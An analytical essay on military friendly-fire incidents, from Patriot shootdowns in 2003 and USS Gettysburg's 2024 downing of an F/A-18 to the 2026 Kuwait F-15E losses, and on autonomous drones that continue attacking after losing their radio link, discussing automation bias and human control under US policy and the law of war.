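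A separate American investigation concluded that the crew had followed the rules and fired in "perceived self-defense". It traced the misidentification to the Tornado's IFF, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but it counted the rules among the causes because they did too little to protect a friendly aircraft that the computer had misclassified.

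### The F-16 and the F/A-18

On 25 March 2003 a Patriot radar targeted an American F-16, and the pilot fired on the radar, according to a 2004 report by FlightGlobal. Nobody died. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, says American forces mistook the battery for an enemy missile system. The pilot was in the loop for that shot, but this did not prevent the misidentification.

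After a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted an additional check before any launch. Hawley explains that they left batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. The system could select a target, but it could not fire until someone made a launcher ready.

On 2 April 2003, two US Navy F/A-18s were flying back to their aircraft carrier from near Karbala in Iraq. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports the official summary of what followed. One Patriot battery identified an F/A-18 as an Iraqi missile and told the battalion's command centre, which designated its path as a missile track. Seconds later, a second battery also identified it as a missile and concluded that it was coming towards the battery. These reports made all three crews more confident. The command centre then ordered two missiles to be fired,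 and Lieutenant Nathan White died in the aircraft.

Hawley gives a different account of the order. He says the officer in charge at the command centre told the batteries, "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer only wanted to prepare for a possible shot. But the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so when the launchers came off standby, the first available one fired. The officer either did not know which mode the batteries were in or had forgotten.

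*Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), an investigation for the Dallas television station CBS 11, supports this version. Riggs had travelled with the battalion but left before the shooting, so he relied on unnamed sources, who said that an order to bring the launchers up to operate set off an automatic launch. The operators could have opened a display showing whether the target was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but the Patriots launched before they could check. *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that the official inquiry also found that soldiers had broken standard launch procedures, although the inquiry's public summary did not say how.

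Accounts also differ on what the radar detected. According to the official summary, the batteries mistook the aircraft for a missile. According to Hawley's later account, radar interference had created a false missile track, and the Patriot interceptor flew towards it, switched on its seeker, found no missile and homed in on the F/A-18 instead.

Riggs saw false tracks on the battalion's screens before the invasion, and the contractor's trainer could not reproduce the fault. An internal Army report said that a battery in Jordan had seen similar tracks, but nobody had warned the units supporting the Marines in Kuwait.

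The MIT physicist Postol suggests in *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft* that two Patriot radars could create a false target when both tracked the same aircraft. A radar measures distance by timing the echo of its own pulse. If it picked up an echo from the other radar's pulse, it could calculate a position where there was nothing. If this guess is right, the second battery's report did little to confirm the first's, because the two radars produced the error together.

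There may never be enough evidence to settle this. According to Riggs, none of the battalion's electronic data recorders was working. On Vincennes, investigators could check the crew's reports against the tapes, but here they had no equivalent recording from the battalion.

Riggs also describes a battery that did not fire. About 100 miles to the south, the other F/A-18's label on the screen had changed from unknown aircraft to missile. The battery had an order to launch, but its officers waited to examine the flight data. They were farther from the apparent threat and had more time.

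### Two mistakes among 41,000 flights

Hawley counts 11 engagements by American Patriot units in the war, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft, so 18 per cent were friendly fire. *Machine Failing* gives 25 per cent, or three of 12, because it includes the F-16 incident. The Patriot did not fire in that incident, so Hawley's figure is the better measure of how often Patriot fired at friendly aircraft.

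The 18 per cent figure is the share of Patriot's engagements that were against friendly aircraft, not the share of friendly aircraft it detected and then attacked. The coalition flew about 41,000 sorties, and only two of them ended in a Patriot attack. If the system and its crews had mistaken one flight in 20,000 for a missile and fired, they would have hit about two friendly aircraft. Because there were only nine enemy missiles to shoot at, those two mistakes made almost a fifth of all engagements friendly fire, which shows that even a very low error rate can be too high when nearly everything in the sky is friendly.

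Patriot did its main job well in 2003. The Defense Science Board found that batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. It judged eight engagements successful and the ninth probably so, and none of the nine missiles caused damage or coalition deaths. The board called this "a substantial success", though the missiles were relatively slow and, unlike the Scuds of 1991, did not break up in flight.

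The board identified three shortfalls behind the friendly-fire incidents:

- Mode 4 IFF worked very poorly. Training exercises had already exposed the problem, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.
- Patriot, Navy ships and radar aircraft did not share and match their tracks well enough. A battery could be "very much alone".
- Patriot's procedures, displays and software suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq there were over 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile.

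The aircraft's faulty IFF and the isolated crew's missing air picture were not faults of Patriot alone, and more human control over firing would not have fixed either.

### When a trained operator adds little

Hawley argues that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". The operators can veto a shot, but they don't know enough to tell when they should, so in practice the computer makes the decision even if a person presses the button.

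This is a problem of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Kahn and colleagues distinguish between failing to act because the machine gave no alert and following a machine's wrong advice. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado made the second kind of error.

Hawley traces the bias to the Army's choices as well as the operators' behaviour. In his 2007 report, he says that Patriot had misclassified tracks in earlier tests. Operator training did not cover the problem, and software updates did not fully fix it. Training focused on "rote drills", and the Army often put inexperienced people in important positions. An Army board of inquiry concluded that Patriot was "too lethal" for crews with such limited training.

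Better training might not be enough, and Hawley himself doubts that he knows what adequate training would look like. Operators may have to watch an uneventful screen for hours and then understand an emergency in seconds, which people are bad at. The Patriot crew that fired at the Tornado also had little evidence against the computer's classification. Even an expert would have had to judge a track that returned no identification signal, without seeing the wider air picture.

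Patriot crews did not always obey the machine in 2003. Riggs reports hundreds of false missile tracks, but Patriots shot down only two friendly aircraft. The day after White's death, Echo Battery, which had fired at his aircraft, saw 15 missile tracks at once. It had lost contact with the command centre and had permission to fire, but its officers no longer trusted the system and held back. "De facto fully automated" is therefore too strong a description of Patriot crews as a whole, though it better fits a crew that has seconds to decide and no reason to suspect an error.

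Hawley would keep automatic mode, because a large missile attack might overwhelm operators who insisted on approving every shot. He wants crews who know when to trust the computer and commanders who use automation only where it suits the threat.

### Army and Navy practice

The Navy's Aegis, which Vincennes carried, offers similar choices. Kahn and colleagues compare them.

| What the crew wants | Aegis | Patriot |
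|---|---|---|
| Identify tracks by hand | Manual identification | Manual identification |
| Let the computer identify tracks | Separate rules for IFF queries, identities and false tracks | Automatic identification mode |
| Let the computer find threats, but wait for a person to fire | Auto SM | Semi-automatic mode |
| Let the computer fire unless a person stops it | Auto-Special | Automatic mode |

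Kahn and colleagues argue that the Army favoured the machine's decisions while the Navy favoured people's, although the two services had similar tools. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, and crews learned to trust it. The Navy had several qualified sailors identify an aircraft, even when Aegis was in an automatic mode. Its training material warned them that IFF might fail and stressed their own responsibility.

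This comparison shows that a weapon's design does not settle how much control people have, but it is weaker evidence that one approach is safer. Aegis ships usually have more people to check a track than the two soldiers in a Patriot van, and Patriot crews in 2003 were preparing for ballistic missiles that left little time for discussion. The Navy manual that Kahn and colleagues quote dates from 1991, three years after Vincennes shot down Flight 655. Under it, sailors had to assume an aircraft was an enemy if time was short and it did not answer correctly. Patriot's crew and computer made much the same inference about the Tornado.

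Kahn and colleagues use Vincennes to show that favouring human judgment has its own risks. Aegis could not tell an airliner from a fighter, so they overstate the case when they say that it had identified the aircraft as civilian and the crew failed to recognise this. The crew did ignore good altitude data.

### What changed after 2003

After the F/A-18 shootdown, the US Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, without its specific approval for each shot. Hawley says this practically took Patriot out of the war, because units often have too little time to request approval when a ballistic missile is incoming. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles, so no one died because of the restriction. Similar restrictions were still in place in 2017.

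The British changes mainly concerned the Tornado. The head of the Royal Air Force's Strike Command recommended that every aircraft check its IFF with a controller after take-off, and that Tornado cockpits show a warning for every kind of IFF failure. The Ministry of Defence said in 2004 that this work was under way. FlightGlobal reported that the air force would fit new IFF equipment to all its Tornado GR4s by mid-2007.

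The US Army changed Patriot's software and tried a new fire coordination centre at battalion level. The centre resembled the room from which an Aegis crew fights, and the Army hoped it would give those making firing decisions a fuller picture than two soldiers in a van could get. Planners also had in mind a new command system to connect air defences more widely. But when soldiers tested the updated Patriot, friendly-fire incidents and the conditions that caused them were still "all-too-frequent", according to Hawley. Many training problems had returned, and he thought they also made it hard to tell from the results whether the new centre worked.

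By 2017 the Army had added checks on firing decisions and accepted that Patriot could be wrong. Trainees practised incidents like those of 2003 and learned to question how the system had classified a track. But Hawley found that the Army had not made training much longer, and that soldiers still moved on before they became experts. Operators continued to make similar mistakes in tests, especially when events did not follow the script.

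## Friendly aircraft shot down over the Red Sea in 2024 and Kuwait in 2026

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the American cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18F Super Hornet over the Red Sea and nearly hit another, because its crew mistook the jets for cruise missiles. The crew had several separate ways to recognise a friendly aircraft, unlike the Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003, who had little to go on except their own computer. On 2 March 2026, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E fighters over Kuwait. All ten aviators in the two incidents survived. A person decided to fire in the Red Sea case and probably in the Kuwaiti one, though the evidence about Kuwait is much more limited.

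### The night of 21 December

Gettysburg was escorting the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman. The carrier, its aircraft and its escorts formed a strike group that was fighting the Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement in Yemen that had been attacking merchant ships. Gettysburg was the group's air defence commander, so its crew had to tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones. Gettysburg had rejoined the group in the Red Sea only on 18 December.

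Marine Corps Times gives the sequence of events from the Navy's 152-page investigation, released in December 2025. The times are in UTC, three hours behind local time.

| Time on 21 December (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| About 17:00 | Truman launches strikes on Yemen |
| About 18:00 to just after 21:00 | Link 16, the group's data link, is down |
| During the evening | The Houthis retaliate sooner than expected, and commanders reassign some strike jets to defend the ships |
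| Before 23:25 | Jets return to the carrier. Gettysburg's crew believe all friendly aircraft have landed and tag two Super Hornets "unknown" |
| 23:25 | Gettysburg fires at the first jet. A lawyer on the strike group's staff sees a friendly track where the crew had reported a missile. Someone calls over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us" |
| 23:26 | Gettysburg has fired at the second jet |
| Until almost 23:30 | The strike group's battle watch captain gives no order to cease fire |

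The crew had good reason to expect missiles. These were the group's first strikes on the Houthis, and according to Fabey in *Investigations highlight mishaps of USS Harry S Truman deployment in Red Sea*, its ships and aircraft then spent several hours defending themselves. According to a US official cited in TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*, they shot down two cruise missiles and two attack drones and had reports of more drones in the air.

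The first Super Hornet was a tanker on its way to land. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* recounts how the jet's two crew members watched the cruiser launch a missile and assumed it was aimed at a Houthi weapon, until the missile turned towards them. They ejected just before it hit. The crew of the second jet, which had recently taken fuel from the first, saw the explosion and then another missile coming at them. The pilot switched on the afterburners and decided to wait "one more second" before ejecting. The missile passed about 100 feet away after its motor burned out, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). Gettysburg tracked a third friendly jet but did not fire at it.

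The battle watch captain watched the fight on the admiral's behalf. Kevin Eyer, a retired Navy captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, explains in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* that a strike group uses "command by negation". The air defence commander can fire without asking, but the admiral or the battle watch captain can overrule the decision. In effect, the cruiser's captain was in the loop. The admiral's staff were on the loop, supervising a person instead of a machine, and the firing could continue unless they intervened.

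The second missile followed the first by about a minute, so an immediate order might have stopped the second shot. Investigators found that the admiral should have stepped in to prevent it, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. The rest of the five-minute delay made no difference to the first two jets but left the third at risk.

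### How friendly jets became "unknown"

Gettysburg was a 34-year-old ship with a modernised combat system. American Homefront Project's *Details remain murky on why a Navy cruiser launched a missile* (2025) reports that the ship was the first cruiser to deploy from a troubled modernisation programme and carried the latest version of Aegis. Vincennes carried an earlier version in 1988.

A ship like this can identify a friendly aircraft in several ways. It can send an IFF query or receive the PPLI messages that each friendly aircraft broadcasts over Link 16 to give its position and identity. It can also use Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC), a network that combines radar data from several ships and aircraft into one shared picture. Operators can recognise the aircraft's radar signals or talk to its pilot.

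Gettysburg's IFF had failed on and off during the deployment. The investigation found out-of-date replies on the screen and missing replies in Mode 5, the encrypted military mode. It also found IFF "not correlating with CEC". This meant the ship could receive a friendly reply and still show the aircraft as unidentified, because the computer had not matched the reply to the right track in CEC's shared picture.

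Link 16 had come back more than two hours before the shooting, so the long outage does not by itself explain the "unknown" tags. But the link had been dropping out for days, and the investigation lists a PPLI problem among the ship's defects. Eyer, who wrote before the Navy released its report and relied on people who knew parts of the story, says the Aegis software sometimes failed to pass on PPLI messages, Mode 5 replies and electronic warfare reports. He also mentions a report that the jet was not transmitting on Link 16. The crew could not have told from the screen whether the jet was not transmitting or the software had failed to pass on its messages.

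Then the ship's helicopter came in to land, and the crew had to switch off part of the coverage of SPY-1, the ship's main radar, to avoid harming it. They restored the coverage only shortly before the shots. Eyer says that at least one operator had already received a friendly Mode 5 reply from the jet. When the radar found the jet again, an operator identified it as a "Vampire", an incoming missile. The ship may have lost the jet's correct identity at this point, because a newly detected object can start as a new track with no identity. An E-2D Hawkeye, a radar aircraft overhead, might have supplied the missing coverage, but its radar was also faulty.

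A new watch took over while the jets were returning. Its operators did not know about the IFF fault, according to The Washington Times (2025). They were therefore likely to attribute a missing reply to the aircraft, even though their own equipment may have caused it.

Aegis also had an automatic safeguard. Eyer explains that the system sends an IFF query before any missile launch and will not fire at an aircraft that returns a valid Mode 5 reply. But if the software delays that reply, Aegis treats a friendly jet as it would a real missile. A single fault could therefore both mislead the operators and disable this safeguard.

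### Seven days out of 45

The equipment faults help explain why the jets had no friendly label, but not why the crew thought no friendly aircraft were still in the air. Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group. A shortage of supply ships had also cut a ten-day joint exercise to two days. One strike group official told investigators there had been no time to find out what did not work and try something else.

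The cruiser responsible for air defence had not helped to plan the strikes. Its watch team did not understand when the jets would leave, how they would return or how the Houthis might respond. Not every unit had received the air wing's air defence plan, and the air defence commander had not fully approved it. When superiors reassigned strike jets to defend the ships, the cruiser's captain, Justin Hodges, was surprised and called them to object. Some radio messages went unacknowledged as the aircraft came back.

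An "unknown" tag is not enough reason to fire in peacetime. According to Eyer, however, the defending ships had orders that night to destroy anything "not positively identified as friendly". This rule protects ships against missiles, which send no identification signal, but it makes a friendly aircraft's safety depend on equipment that may be broken.

### The Navy's verdict on the captain

The investigation concluded that the captain should not have fired, given all the information "available" to him, and called his decision "neither reasonable nor prudent". But it also found that he had "low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him regain it. Whether the verdict is fair depends on how much of that information reached him.

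| Evidence that a jet was friendly | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Mode 5 IFF reply | At least one operator received it before the ship reduced its radar coverage |
| Signals from the jet's own radar | An operator recognised them and reported this by pressing a button, but the software did not pass the report on |
| Link 16 position message | The ship had a known problem with these messages, and the jet may not have been sending them |
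| CEC's shared picture | IFF replies did not always match its tracks |
| Plan for the jets' return | The watch team did not understand it |
| Warning by voice | Someone on the carrier said on the air defence circuit that the jet was friendly, but did not insist |

Eyer is the source for the Mode 5 reply, the radar signals and the voice warning. These details fit the investigation's finding that "multiple data points" should have shown that the aircraft were friendly. Eyer also says that CEC was down that night, that the crew knew this and had failed to report it, and that a working CEC would have prevented the mistake. The last claim is probably too confident, since investigators found that IFF sometimes failed to match CEC even when both were running.

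The Navy's conclusion is well supported if "available" means that someone in the strike group had the information, but weaker if it means that Hodges knew it when he decided to fire. The investigation partly answers this objection by concluding that he could have understood the ship's defects and its crew's lack of skill, and acted on both. That seems fair for the IFF equipment, which had failed often enough that he should have distrusted a missing reply, but less fair for the software. Eyer says that the Navy delivered it with serious faults and did not tell the crew, and that engineers ashore had known about the problem with electronic warfare reports since 2021.

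As well as criticising the captain, the investigation found that watchstanders across the strike group had "sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident" but did not give "forceful backup", which means challenging a mistake until someone corrects it. On Vincennes, too, speaking up once had not been enough.

A captain who waits for certainty may lose the ship to a real missile. That risk justifies the first shot better than the second, because by 23:25 people in the group were realising that the target was friendly. TWZ reports that the cruiser's crew ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire.

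None of these accounts lists an automatic firing mode as a cause. Investigators treated the shots as the captain's decisions, so a human was in the loop. Requiring one more officer on the cruiser to approve the launch might not have helped if that officer had seen the same "unknown" label. A more useful check would have been to ask the carrier's crew, who were expecting the jets, whether any were still in the air.

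### A fault across the fleet

The Navy's public explanations differed in emphasis. The summary in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists a lack of joint training, forceful backup and cohesion as causes. It does not mention IFF or Link 16. But at a press briefing the same day, a Navy officer said that the problem connecting IFF with other systems was "not just a cruiser issue" and that the Navy had found it "across the board".

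Another officer said the Navy had spent over $55 million since the shootdown on fixing Aegis deficiencies. This figure covers more than the IFF fault, and the repairs were still under way in December 2025. The Navy had also started 15 training initiatives.

The age of Gettysburg is a poor explanation for the fault, since other types of ship had it too. Congressional investigators had found many problems with the cruiser's modernisation, including a gun mount that contractors first installed at the wrong height, and the crew found more electrical and propulsion problems before deploying. None of these problems explains why IFF software would fail to match a reply to a track. The fault cannot fully explain the shootdown either. More than 30 Navy warships had taken part in the fighting, so the lack of training and the particular failures that night probably mattered too.

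Later tests gave more reason to worry about the modernised cruisers. *Aegis Modernization Program*, a report by the Pentagon's weapons testing office (DOT&E), describes trials in March 2025 on USS Chosin, a sister ship of Gettysburg. When Chosin practised tracking targets with a destroyer over CEC, testers found performance problems in both Aegis and CEC. Mechanical and electrical trouble also shortened the trials. The public report does not say whether Chosin had the same IFF fault as Gettysburg.

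### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

At about 7 a.m. on 2 March 2026, on the third day of the American war with Iran, three F-15Es came down over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM, the US military command for the Middle East, said in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that "Kuwaiti air defenses" had shot them down by mistake during attacks by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. Jennings notes in *Iran conflict 2026* (2026) that neither CENTCOM nor the Kuwaiti defence ministry identified the unit responsible.

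Early rumours were that a ground-based missile system had shot down the jets. The Wall Street Journal then reported, citing three people familiar with initial reports, that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter was responsible. TWZ could not confirm this but wrote in *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible* that the damage to one of the aircraft seemed to fit an air-to-air attack. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* also cites sources who said that at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 was probably responsible. Ryan's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* summarises the most detailed account, in which a single fighter launched three missiles while responding to Iranian drones.

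These reports are compatible with CENTCOM's statement, because a country's air defences can include fighters. But CENTCOM declined to confirm them and does not appear to have published a final investigation. In June 2026, CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* (2026) reported that one of the pilots had lost a second aircraft to a missile over Iran about a month after the first. The Washington Examiner's *F-15 pilot shot down over Iran was downed in Kuwait month prior* (2026) still attributed the Kuwait losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses".

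The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) asks why the Kuwaiti pilot did not identify the F-15Es before firing, since both types carry IFF. Three transponders are unlikely to have failed independently at once, so a common cause is more plausible. The pilot may not have sent a query, or the F/A-18 may have lacked the right codes, as the Patriot battery did in 2003. All three F-15Es could also have had the same wrong setting. No public evidence shows which explanation is correct.

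If a Kuwaiti pilot did fire, the case shows that direct human control does not prevent misidentification. The pilot would have selected the targets and released the missiles, perhaps three times in a row. There is no basis for blaming automation in that case, because nobody has reported that an automatic system chose the targets or misidentified them to the pilot. If a ground battery fired instead, automation could have played a part, because some batteries can engage targets automatically. The public would need to know which mode the crew had chosen to tell whether it did.

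Another friendly-fire case followed on 4 December 2026, when the pilot of an American F-16 ejected near the Strait of Hormuz. CENTCOM's preliminary assessment blamed "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*). *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz* (Pitas and Lang, 2026) reports that this was the military's first public explanation. It is unclear whether a weapon hit the F-16, and Slayton does not say whether the other aircraft had a pilot on board. CENTCOM said Iranian forces had just launched several drone and missile attacks in the area, so the mistake again came when crews were expecting hostile aircraft.

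## Drones that keep attacking after their radio link is cut

An armed drone's control mode can change mid-flight. For example, a pilot may be steering a drone by radio and have picked out a vehicle on a video screen when a jammer cuts the link. Like the uncrewed boat in the earlier task group example, the drone then follows an instruction that people loaded before launch.

### What the drone does next

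| After the link fails, the drone | Who selects the target | US category | Human position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aborts | Nobody, as there is no attack | Semi-autonomous | In the loop |
| Continues to the approved target | The operator, before the link failed | Semi-autonomous | In the loop, but unable to call off the attack |
| Searches for anything that fits a description | The software | Autonomous | Out of the loop |

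A drone that a pilot steers by hand until impact may not belong in the table, because the Department of Defense exempts manually guided munitions from its directive.

The Russian Molniya, a cheap attack drone made of foam and plywood, continues to the target its operator approved even if jamming cuts the radio link. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* explains that the operator locks onto a target, and software then follows it in the camera image and corrects the drone's course. Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 of one version, the Molniya-2, in September 2025 alone, so this behaviour is already common.

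The Molniya's software tracks a moving patch that contrasts with the background, without recognising what the patch is. If a second vehicle crossed in front of the target, the software might follow the wrong one, and the operator could no longer correct it. The Molniya would still count as semi-autonomous despite this error.

A drone that searches for a new target after losing its link is no longer semi-autonomous, because no person chose that target. It is not operator-supervised either, because nobody can stop it without one. In the 2012 version of its directive on autonomy in weapons, the US Department of Defense required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be designed so that they would not select and engage new targets by themselves if communications failed.

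The 2023 version omits that sentence, but under its definitions a drone that starts searching is still an autonomous weapon. It also requires a weapon to complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If the weapon can't, it must end the engagement or get further instructions from an operator. Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, notes that the limit on area is new and concludes that the Pentagon can't field autonomous weapons "unbounded in time and geography". Losing the link doesn't by itself require a weapon to stop if it is still within those limits. But if it can't stay within them, it must end the engagement, because it can't receive further instructions.

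### Libya, Spiderweb and the V2U

| Case | Reported behaviour without a link | US category if true | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kargu-2, Libya, 2020 | Finds and attacks its own targets | Autonomous | Weak |
| Operation Spiderweb, Russia, June 2025 | Continues to a target an operator designated | Semi-autonomous | Good that operators chose targets, thin that software finished any attack |
| V2U, Ukraine, since February 2025 | Finds and attacks its own targets | Autonomous | Fairly good for drones recovered in late 2025, weaker for earlier attacks |

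The Kargu-2 is a small attack drone made by the Turkish company STM. A United Nations panel (2021) reported that forces allied with the Tripoli government used remotely piloted combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" to pursue the retreating troops of the rival commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel said the autonomous systems could attack without a data connection to an operator, which amounted to a "fire, forget and find" capability.

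The "or" makes it unclear which weapon struck whom, and the panel describes what the software allowed, not a particular attack in which a drone chose its target. A drone flying on to an already approved target also needs no data connection, so the claim that the drones selected targets autonomously depends largely on the word "find". The panel based its account of the fighting on confidential military sources, UN reporting, two published papers, its own analysis and social media, but it doesn't say which of these supports the sentence about the drones.

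The panel also mentions "significant casualties", but seems to mean losses among Haftar's Pantsir air-defence systems. Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) notes that the panel does not say for certain that autonomous weapons killed anyone. Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* reports that STM denied that the drone had attacked autonomously. STM has an obvious interest in denying this, but the panel gives little evidence to the contrary.

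Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack on Russian bomber bases on 1 June 2025, is much better documented. UNN's *The most audacious operation of modern warfare*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that 117 drones took off from four trucks inside Russia while pilots in Kyiv guided them over mobile phone networks. The Security Service of Ukraine says the attack destroyed 41 aircraft.

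Janes quotes the service as saying that some drones lost their signal and used artificial intelligence to continue along a planned route. Each warhead then went off automatically on reaching "a specifically designated target". If so, the drones remained semi-autonomous. Just Security says the software could also identify and prioritise targets. The drones might still count as semi-autonomous in that case if the operator had selected a particular group of parked bombers and the software only chose among them.

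The released footage mostly shows human piloting. Lawfare argues that an ordinary open-source autopilot flew the drones to set points, where pilots seem to have taken over. The drones moved at about 10 metres per second, although their frames could reach 40, and one landed on an aircraft's wing. A careful pilot might fly this way over a delayed connection. But footage sent over a working link can't show what happened to a drone that had lost its link, so the service's own statement remains the main evidence that software took over. That claim is at least plausible, since CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* lists target tracking and last-mile navigation among the tasks for which Ukraine already uses AI.

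The V2U is a Russian attack drone with a warhead of about three kilograms. Ukrainian military intelligence says it can "autonomously search for and select targets", according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). It carries an Nvidia computing module and seems to navigate by comparing the ground below with stored images. But the early drones had a modem and a Ukrainian SIM card, through which a pilot could fly them.

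In May 2025, seven V2U drones attacked the village of Velykyi Burluk. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian electronic warfare expert who has examined recovered V2Us, said they had apparently detected vehicles near a parcel depot and people at a market. They formed a circle, apparently using coloured wing markings to keep track of one another, and dived. The OECD's *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine* (2025) records the market attack as an AI incident, but its only evidence is news reports.

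Better evidence came from drones that Ukraine intercepted in 2025. According to CSIS, those from June and July had modems, while those from October and November had no external communication system. No operator could have flown the later drones or approved their targets in flight. A drone without a modem might select its own targets or simply fly to fixed coordinates, but one that only flew to fixed coordinates would have little need for a powerful computer and image-recognition software.

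The hardware evidence doesn't settle what happened at Velykyi Burluk, because the attack came months before the drones without modems appeared. A pilot may have chosen the targets. If the software chose them, it may have misidentified civilian vehicles as military ones, or developers may have programmed it to attack civilian vehicles because both armies use them. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* points out that software can recognise a howitzer fairly easily, but has little to distinguish a military car from a civilian one unless it detects soldiers getting in.

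The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* argued in June 2025 that drones with machine learning still generally needed an operator. This description fits the early V2U and most other drones of the time, but not the later V2Us.

### A tank formation that scatters

Spiderweb's targets were parked aircraft, which were unlikely to move before the drones arrived. The swarm in Just Security's example has a harder task, because the tank formation a commander chose as its target scatters before the swarm arrives.

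Suppose ten tanks are at a crossroads, each able to drive at 30 kilometres per hour. If they scatter five minutes before the swarm arrives, they could be anywhere within 2.5 kilometres, an area of about 20 square kilometres. If they scatter 20 minutes before, they could be anywhere within 10 kilometres, an area of about 314 square kilometres. Quadrupling the time makes the area 16 times larger, and makes the swarm much more likely to find tanks that were never at the crossroads.

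Whether the commander's approval still covers a tank depends on what connects that tank to the original sighting:

- If a reconnaissance drone has followed it all the way, it is still a tank the commander selected, however far it has driven.
- If nobody followed it but there are good grounds to believe no other tanks are within reach, the connection is an inference, though a reasonable one.
- If other tanks may be nearby, the swarm has only their appearance to go on. It is then attacking a type of target, which makes it an autonomous weapon under the US definitions.

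Ordering the swarm to stop after ten hits would not solve this, because the order limits how many tanks it destroys but doesn't determine which ones. Friendly and enemy tanks are especially hard to tell apart by appearance in Ukraine, where both armies use Soviet-designed models.

The law of war requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, divides this duty into gathering information, judging its reliability, deciding whether the target is lawful and identifying the particular object. A commander can do much of the first three before launch, but the swarm has to find the individual tanks, so on Sari's view the duty isn't complete when the commander activates the swarm. Sari contrasts this with the International Committee of the Red Cross's view, which suggests that the operator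 must finish verifying before launch. On that stricter view, a commander who can't know which tanks the swarm will find may not be able to send it lawfully.

On either view, the earlier approval alone is not enough to attack a tank in the third situation. With a working link, the swarm could send a picture and wait for an answer. Without a link, it should leave that tank alone if the commander meant only the ten tanks at the crossroads. If the commander instead ordered an attack on any enemy tank in the valley, the order may be lawful, but it would use the swarm as an autonomous weapon.

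### Friendly jammers, guns and troops

A jammer transmits noise on the frequencies that enemy drones use, so it may also cut the links of nearby friendly drones that use the same frequencies. A crew that switches on an old jammer to protect a trench could change the control mode of a neighboring unit's drone. If the drone aborts, the force has wasted it. If it starts searching for targets, the jammer crew has unknowingly removed human control, perhaps while the drone is still above friendly soldiers.

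The United Nations panel described a Koral jammer, howitzers, rocket launchers and attack drones supporting the same offensive in Libya. The jammer neutralised Haftar's small reconnaissance drones. The panel's account of the offensive mentions no effect on friendly drones, but a weapon that needed no radio link could have flown through the jamming, a clear military advantage.

Units can lower the risk by agreeing on separate frequencies or on periods when the jammers stay off, although the trench is exposed during those periods. They can also control a drone through a fibre-optic cable, which radio noise doesn't affect, but CSIS notes that the cable's weight reduces range and payload. These measures don't help if the enemy cuts the link, so crews still need to know what each drone will do without it.

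If friendly infantry enter a target area, an officer can radio artillery crews to hold their next shells, but can't call off a drone that is already searching there without a link. Armies have long coordinated fire with no-fire areas and "kill boxes", which are blocks of the map that commanders open and close to attack at set times. Michael Carey's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Lieber Institute, 2026) proposes extending these measures to autonomous drones.

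### Limits on area, time and target

Carey argues that a person can approve every attack only with a working link, enough time and enough attention, and that the war in Ukraine has undermined all three. Ukraine's drone commander describes a zone about 25 kilometres deep on each side of the front where drones make movement close to suicidal. Jamming there regularly cuts links, and many operators finish their work when they lock onto a target, hundreds of metres before impact. Where links survive, operators may have only seconds to approve a target, and Carey does not regard such quick approval as real judgment. War on the Rocks makes a similar argument about a possible war in the Indo-Pacific, where American forces may not have reliable communications.

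If every drone aborts when it loses its link, the enemy can stop them all with just a jammer. This is a good tactical reason to let a drone continue to an approved target. The main drawback is that nobody can call off the attack if, say, an ambulance pulls up beside the target. It is a weaker reason to let the drone search for a target itself, because then no person has chosen the target.

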